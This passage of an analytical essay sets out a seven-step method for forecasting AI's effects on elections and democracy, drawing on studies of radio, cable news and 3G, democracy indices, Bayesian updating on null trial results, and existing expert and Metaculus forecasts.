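The speed of AI's spread is the worst problem for research on its political effects. 3G spread slowly, so economists could compare regions that had it with regions that didn't yet. ChatGPT became available in most countries almost at once to anyone with an internet connection, leaving researchers few such comparisons. Italy blocked it for about four weeks in 2023, but the block was too short and too early to teach us much about politics.

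Randomized trials have trouble finding a comparison group with no exposure to AI. Every group in the trial by Velez and colleagues used a chatbot, so the trial measured the effect of hidden instructions, not of chatbots in general. Conlon and Schwardmann had a group without a chatbot, but only for the length of a survey. Even people who avoid chatbots read AI summaries in their search results and posts that other people wrote with AI. Researchers trying to estimate what politics would look like without AI may therefore have less evidence to work with than those who studied Facebook.

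### Whether AI is unlike any earlier medium

Someone who takes these differences seriously may conclude that the history of media is irrelevant to forecasting AI's effects. The printing press, radio and the internet all carried messages that people had written. AI writes its own messages, responds to its audience, argues better than champion debaters and may replace the people whose cooperation governments need. On this view, small effects from Facebook are no reason to expect small effects from AI, just as small effects from the telegraph would have been no reason to expect them from Facebook.

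Skeptics reply that people said much the same about every earlier medium. Simon points out that after the Brexit referendum and the American election of 2016, many people believed the company Cambridge Analytica had swung both by aiming personalized messages at voters. Later research largely debunked the idea, yet people now make the same prediction about AI. The claim about soldiers is also old. Von Knebel quotes a military writer who argued in 1995 that advanced weapons "make large numbers of soldiers irrelevant", but Russia and Ukraine have since sent hundreds of thousands of soldiers to a war full of drones.

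The history of earlier media is a strong reason to doubt that AI will make voters believe whatever it tells them. People expected earlier media to do the same, and the obstacles that prevented it, such as limited attention and party loyalty, still exist. But earlier media are an imperfect guide to AI, because each new medium has differed from earlier ones in some respect. The internet, for example, helped populists in Europe in a way that researchers would not have predicted from studies of television.

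The reply is weakest on automation. Past predictions that machines would end mass armies failed because the machines still needed people to operate, supply and repair them. Whether that remains true of AI depends on what AI can do, and past panics about radio or television are not evidence about that.

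## How to forecast AI's effects on society

Seven steps, taken in order, guard against the mistakes earlier forecasters made. They suit questions about persuasion, hostility and elections, but for questions about automation, the cases in step 3 would have to come from outside the history of media.

### 1. Fix the outcome, the index and the date

Nobody can score the forecast "AI will damage American democracy" until the forecaster names a measure, because the measures disagree. V-Dem's score for the United States dropped to 0.57 in 2025, a fall of 18 percent of the scale. In *Democracy Index 2025* (2026), which covers 167 countries and is compiled by EIU, The Economist's research arm, the US score fell by only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 2 percent. EIU credits the courts with limiting the damage. A forecaster who had predicted a collapse would look right by V-Dem's score but alarmist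 by EIU's.

Headlines are an even worse guide. EIU announced that democracy had stabilized after eight years of decline, while V-Dem asked whether the democratic era was unraveling, yet both organizations' world averages barely moved. BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides in EIU democracy ranking* (2026) reports that EIU's rose from 5.17 to 5.19. Much of V-Dem's pessimism comes from weighting countries by population. Nord and colleagues find that democracy is back to its 1978 level with that weighting, but only to its 1995 level if every country counts equally.

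V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, which changes old scores, so a forecast needs to name an edition as well as an index. For example, there would be little dispute about how to judge the forecast "The United States will score below 0.50 on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index for 2028, in the edition published in 2029."

Forecasts of how many people will use AI need to specify what kind of use they mean. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, and the median expert expected AI to provide daily companionship to 15 percent of American adults by 2030. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet already have social interactions with chatbots. The two figures are compatible because a person can chat with a bot occasionally without relying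 on it for company every day. If the panel's question had left out the word "daily", the forecast would already look too low.

### 2. Forecast the change and its cause separately

V-Dem's 2029 edition will show whether the American score fell below 0.50, but not whether AI caused the fall, because nobody will have seen the same years without AI. A forecaster should therefore estimate the two separately, since a prediction that AI will wreck American democracy may rest mostly on expectations about the president. For example, she might give a 40 percent chance that the score falls below 0.50 and, if it does, a 10 percent chance that AI caused at least a fifth of the fall. The chance of both is then 4 percent.

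Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 experts saw some recovery in American democracy since the low points of Donald Trump's second term. At the time, campaigns were spending far more on AI ads than ever before. The recovery doesn't prove that AI helped democracy, and by the same reasoning a falling index wouldn't prove that AI harmed it.

A forecast about cause can still be checked if it specifies in advance what evidence would settle it. One such forecast would be that by the end of 2028, a preregistered trial with at least 5,000 participants will find that eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use changes affective polarization by more than 0.05 standard deviations. That forecast can be proven wrong, though it covers only one of the steps by which chatbots might affect democratic institutions.

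Causes are also easier to establish for single events than for trends. Investigators can often work out why a power grid failed, but they have no comparable way to work out why trust in a government fell over ten years. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, also collects forecasts of single events from the public and from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

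### 3. Start from cases that went both ways

A forecaster who starts with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, is less likely to decide too soon whether a technology's effects will be good or bad, as Clinton did with the internet. But the reference class has to include both good and bad effects.

German radio is the best corrective to forecasts based on a technology alone, because the same medium pushed voters in opposite directions within three years. Until 1929 German stations broadcast mostly music, lectures and other apolitical programs. The government then added political news that favored it and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis controlled the stations and had five weeks to use them before the last competitive election.

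Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used the location and power of transmitters to work out which places had good reception, and compared how votes changed there and elsewhere. They estimate that radio lowered the Nazi vote by about 4 points in 1930, from 22.3 to 18.2 percent, and raised it by about 3 points in March 1933, from 41.0 to 43.9 percent. The 1933 gain was roughly a quarter of the Nazis' rise since the previous November. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings that spring, and the comparison leaves out any effect this terror had on the vote in all places alike.

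American cable news shows how much an effect can grow. Each cable company numbers its channels, and people watch a channel more when its number is low. Fox News's number in a given town depended largely on which slots were free when the local company added it. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the channel number as an instrumental variable and found that watching Fox News for 2.5 more minutes a week raised the Republican presidential vote share by 0.3 percentage points among people who watched more because of its number.

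They then built a model in which people choose channels they agree with and the channels also change their views. According to the model, taking Fox News off cable would have lowered the Republican vote share by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because more people were watching and the channel had moved to the right. The last figure depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the estimate for 2.5 minutes of viewing. The estimated effect of MSNBC, a rival channel that turned liberal only around 2006, was zero, with a wide margin of error.

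Nearly every American county could receive *The Rush Limbaugh Show*, so researchers couldn't compare places with and without it. In *Competing for Attention*, Amarasinghe and Raschky (2022) instead compared counties by how much competition the show faced from FM stations, using signals that happened to spill over from elsewhere. They emphasize their finding that one standard deviation more exposure to the show raised Trump's vote share by about 2.5 percentage points in 2016 and 3 points in 2020.

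Those figures come from a comparison that doesn't adjust for other differences between counties. Once the researchers account for geography, population, income and past voting, their estimates imply about 0.7 points in 2016 and 1.1 in 2020. A forecaster who used the unadjusted figures would start about three times too high. The researchers also find a clear effect on presidential votes only from 2000, 12 years after Limbaugh's show went national.

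In these cases, and in the studies of 3G in Europe, a new medium moved the national vote by between 0 and about 6 points. The true range is probably lower, because researchers tend to study famous broadcasters and journals tend to prefer striking results. Which side gained depended largely on who controlled the content. A reasonable starting forecast would be that AI persuasion will move a large democracy's vote by 0 to 3 points over ten years, with a small chance of 6 or more and no presumption about which side gains.

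### 4. Condition on the regime and the product

A single worldwide forecast would average together effects that point in opposite directions. 3G mobile internet lowered confidence in governments where the internet was uncensored, but had no effect where it was censored. Effects also depended on the audience. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts led to more denunciations and deportations of Jews in places with a long history of anti-Semitism, which they identified partly from pogroms during the Black Death. In places without that history, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

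A forecaster should say what kind of country and what kind of chatbot the forecast covers. If there is a 10 percent chance that a government takes control of its country's most popular chatbot and gains 3 points from it, and a 90 percent chance that the effects of rival chatbots cancel out, the average effect is 0.3 points, which matches neither outcome. A reader who sees only the average might reasonably ignore it and miss the one-in-ten chance that the government gains 3 points.

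*AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding* describes a pilot score for how well countries could withstand democratic backsliding accelerated by AI. Denmark scores highest, at 86.2, and China lowest, at 28.6. The top ten are all liberal democracies. The idea is useful, but such a score may mostly measure how democratic a country already is. V-Dem had long classed the United States as a liberal democracy too, until its score fell sharply in 2025. Nobody will know whether the pilot scores predict how well countries withstand backsliding until someone compares them with what happens later.

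It also helps to make separate forecasts for different rates of AI progress, because experts have trouble predicting the rate, and a forecast that assumes slow progress without saying so could soon be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked panelists how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

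### 5. Multiply out the chain

The commonest error about deepfakes was to count them and stop there. Breaking an effect into parts forces a forecaster to say how a message gets from a computer to a ballot:

effect on the result = adoption × exposure × effect per exposure × persistence × shared direction

Adoption is the share of voters who ask a chatbot about the election. Exposure is the share of those voters whose chatbot argues for one side. Persistence is how much of the change in opinion lasts until the vote. Shared direction is how consistently the conversations favor the same side. If 60 percent favor one party and 40 percent the other, only the difference, 20 percent of conversations, affects the result.

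| Input | Central case | Extreme case |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 8% | 20% |
| Exposure | 50% | 100% |
| Effect per exposure | 21 points | 21 points |
| Persistence | 40% | 100% |
| Shared direction | 20% | 100% |
| Effect on the result | 0.07 points | 4.2 points |

The 8 percent is Pew's figure for the 2026 midterms, and the 20 percent is the share of voters who said in another survey that they planned to use AI. Velez and colleagues measured the 21-point effect for one open conversation about basic income. The 40 percent is roughly the share of the effect that remained after a month in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. The figures for exposure and shared direction are guesses, as are the 100 percent figures in the extreme case.

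In the central case, chatbots would change the result only if the race were almost tied. The estimate may be too high, because voters are probably harder to persuade about candidates than about basic income. The formula also leaves out what users tell their friends. Accounting for that with the sixfold multiplier from Facebook's 2010 voting message would raise the estimate to about 0.4 points.

The extreme case is about 60 times the central one. As the table shows, higher adoption and better persistence each multiply the effect by 2.5, fuller exposure doubles it, and moving from a 60–40 split to every conversation pushing the same way multiplies it by five. So it is most useful to watch whether the popular chatbots start to lean the same way, more than how many people use them. Martin and Yurukoglu reached a similar conclusion about television, calculating that the news channels could sway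 elections much more if fewer companies owned them.

Adoption is still worth following because it could rise quickly. In an early 2025 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 34 percent of American chatbot users said they used chatbots to get news and political information. If half of all adults used chatbots, that would be 17 percent of adults, close to the figure in the extreme case, though it would include people who got any political news this way.

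### 6. Update on null results in proportion

A null result is some evidence that a technology is harmless, though people tend to treat it as either proof or no evidence at all. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much a forecaster should change her estimate. Suppose that before the trial she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that chatbots have a large effect on polarization. If the effect is large, a trial like this one would still find nothing 60 percent of the time, perhaps because it is short and treats people one at a time. If the effect is small, the trial would find nothing 90 percent of the time. With these illustrative numbers, a null result lowers her estimate from 30 percent to about 22 percent.

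In 1,000 cases like this one, the effect is large in 300, and the trial produces a null result in 180 of those. The effect is small in the other 700, and the trial produces a null result in 630 of those. Of the 810 null results, 180 come from large effects, so the chance of a large effect after a null result is 180 ÷ 810, or 22 percent. The chance was 30 percent before the trial, so the forecaster should be only a little less worried.

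A null result justifies a bigger change in the forecast when the trial was less likely to miss a large effect. If the trial would miss one only 10 percent of the time, a null result would lower a 30 percent probability of a large effect to under 5 percent. Researchers often publish the chance that their trial would miss an effect of a given size. The French trial by Arceneaux and colleagues, for instance, had a 20 percent chance of missing an effect of 0.14 SD. That figure is for effects on individuals, and the chance of missing a large effect on a whole society is higher because of spillover.

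The same arithmetic shows that someone who dismisses null results because short trials can never detect the harm can't consistently cite the alarming results as evidence. She should say that a null result is 90 percent likely whether the effect is large or small, so a null leaves her probability of a large effect at 30 percent. A trial that did find an effect would also leave it at 30 percent, because she believes such trials can't tell the two cases apart. For someone who accepts the original numbers, a trial that found an effect would raise the probability to 63 percent.

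Two null results should move a forecaster less than twice as far as one if the trials share a weakness. Five month-long trials of individual users, for example, can all miss slow or society-wide effects. Old results also lose value as a technology changes. The estimated effect of Fox News was almost 14 times as large in 2008 as in 2000, so a forecast for 2008 based only on the 2000 election would have been badly wrong. It makes sense to write down in advance when to stop relying on an early finding, such as when use has doubled or campaigns have found a new way to use the product.

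### 7. Collect the comparison data now

Economists could study how 3G affected people's views of their governments because Gallup had been surveying those views before 3G arrived. Research on AI's effects also needs data from before the technology spreads, and some chances to collect it have already passed.

Baseline surveys are the cheapest part. Researchers could ask the same people every few months how much they use chatbots, what they use them for, and how they feel about political parties and elections. Companies could also release new features in some regions before others, in random order. For instance, a company could release a tool that remembers users' political views in half of the American states six months before the rest. Researchers also need anonymized records of chatbots' answers to audit them. Without guaranteed access, they depend on a company's permission, as the academics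 who worked with Meta did.

A sudden loss of access to AI models can help researchers measure their effects if a survey is already running. On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for all foreign nationals, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Surveying the same users in several countries in May and again in July could have shown what people did without the models. But many would have switched to another chatbot, so the survey would have measured the effect of losing a favorite model more than the effect of living without AI.

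National social media bans are rarely clean experiments, though they are appealing to study because they affect everyone at once. In September 2025 Nepal's government banned 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption rose up, and the protests forced a change of government. EIU cut Nepal's democracy score by 0.59 that year, one of the largest falls in the world. Comparing Nepal before and after the ban would be weak evidence of how social media affects politics, because the ban was itself a political event. A ban that follows a planned timetable and causes little protest would be more informative.

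### The numerical forecasts so far

The expert panel's forecast about democracy is the most relevant one on record. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian by EIU's classification, and the median expert expects that number to stay about the same through 2040. If AI progresses rapidly, however, the median expert sees roughly a 25 percent chance that the number will reach at least four, which the institute describes as two of today's eight large democracies becoming authoritarian.

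This question does well on the first step because it specifies an index, a threshold and a date. *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, from The Common Sense, explains that EIU classes a country as authoritarian if it scores below 4 out of 10. The choice of index matters a great deal, because V-Dem already classes India as an autocracy. If the question covers whichever ten economies are largest in 2040, the count could also rise because an authoritarian country's economy grows into the top ten.

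The forecast looks high compared with the historical record. For a 25 percent chance that two or more of the eight democracies become authoritarian, each would need about a 12 percent chance, assuming the chances are equal and independent. In the 19 years of the EIU index, 13 countries have fallen from "hybrid", the category just above authoritarian, to authoritarian, and 7 have risen out of authoritarianism. Those 13 started with scores between 4 and 6. The eight large democracies all score above 6, so each would have to fall through the whole hybrid range in 14 years.

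There are two ways to defend the number. The falls may not be independent, since one technology or one ally's collapse could bring down several democracies at once. The panel was also imagining a world in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, and the last 19 years may be a poor guide to that world. Von Knebel's argument about rulers who no longer need workers or soldiers would apply there.

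The forecast is less good at isolating AI's effect, because a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. A race between the United States and China, for example, might speed up AI and also give governments an excuse to crack down at home. The institute claims only that its scenarios partially identify the extra risk.

Panels also have trouble with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report and *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that the panelists had estimated how their colleagues would later judge AI's progress, while the report had presented their answers as the probabilities of different futures. The form of an answer can matter even more than the question. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in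 percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

The panel's question about happiness is better designed, because Gallup's polling will show whether the forecasts were right. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Gallup World Poll's average score for life satisfaction was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Most groups of forecasters expect about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progresses slowly or rapidly. The panelists sensibly looked at past shocks, noting that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic moved the score much. But the forecast could come true even if AI made American teenagers miserable and Indian farmers happier, because a world average can hide such differences.

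The panel also asked whether AI will make Americans better or worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. Among experts, 68 percent said worse, as did 67 percent of the public and 51 percent of superforecasters. As in the canvass by Pew and Elon University, these figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities, and no existing measure of meaningful relationships could settle the question.

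Most questions on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, come with rules for resolving them. In August 2025, 94 forecasters answering *What will be the Economist Democracy Index for the United States* (Metaculus, 2025) expected the country to score 7.37 on EIU's index for 2026. That question should resolve in March 2027, but it doesn't cover causes. *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a bolder question, on which 36 forecasters have settled at 13 percent. Its date depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and people disagree about what would count as AGI.

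Another Metaculus question shows the risk of forecasting a count that depends on a cut-off. Forecasters expected 1.09 billion people to be living in liberal democracies in 2025, but Nord and colleagues counted 0.6 billion. Much of the difference is the 343 million people of the United States, which V-Dem stopped classifying as a liberal democracy that year. A forecast of the average democracy score would have missed by much less.

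Metaculus's most ambitious effort is its Democracy Threat Index, described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*. It combines forecasts on 153 specific events, such as a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a state election, which forecasters thought 3.5 percent likely in 2026. The expected level of the index for 2027–2028 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and then settled at 39 percent. The questions are concrete and public, but someone had to choose them, and a list written in 2025 will include the threats people worried about that year. That makes comparisons with earlier years unreliable.

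The blog suggests asking forecasters what the index would be under each candidate's presidency. Forecasters could likewise estimate the index for 2032 if Congress has banned AI-made political ads by then, and again if it has not. A Congress willing to pass such a ban would probably protect elections in other ways, so the difference between the two forecasts would overstate the ban's effect. The forecasts would still be more informative than another survey of how worried people are.

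### Acting before anyone can prove the cause

The obvious objection to this approach is that it takes too long. If governments wait until researchers can attribute a national trend to AI, the harm may already be done, and it may persist after its cause is gone. Scharfbillig and colleagues make this argument and recommend testing remedies on minimum viable evidence.

The objection is right about policy, but it doesn't require lowering the standard for claims about cause. Governments can act on expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule requiring AI companies to open their chatbots' political answers to outside auditors would cost $50 million a year. A large effect on elections would do $1 billion of damage a year, and the rule would prevent half of it. At the 22 percent probability of a large effect from the worked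 example, the rule would prevent $110 million of expected damage a year, more than twice its cost. It would be worth adopting at any probability above 10 percent, so legislators could support it even if they think AI probably has little effect on elections.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because someone who wants a policy can usually find a probability that justifies it. The gap between 5 percent and 1 in 15 million shows that such estimates may mean little without a track record. Remedies can also do harm. Nepal's ban set off an uprising, and a government with the power to switch off chatbots to protect an election can also use that power to win. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and of little use to an autocrat, such as audits and disclosure rules. If a lottery decided which states adopted an audit rule a year before the others,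 researchers would also gain a comparison they now lack.
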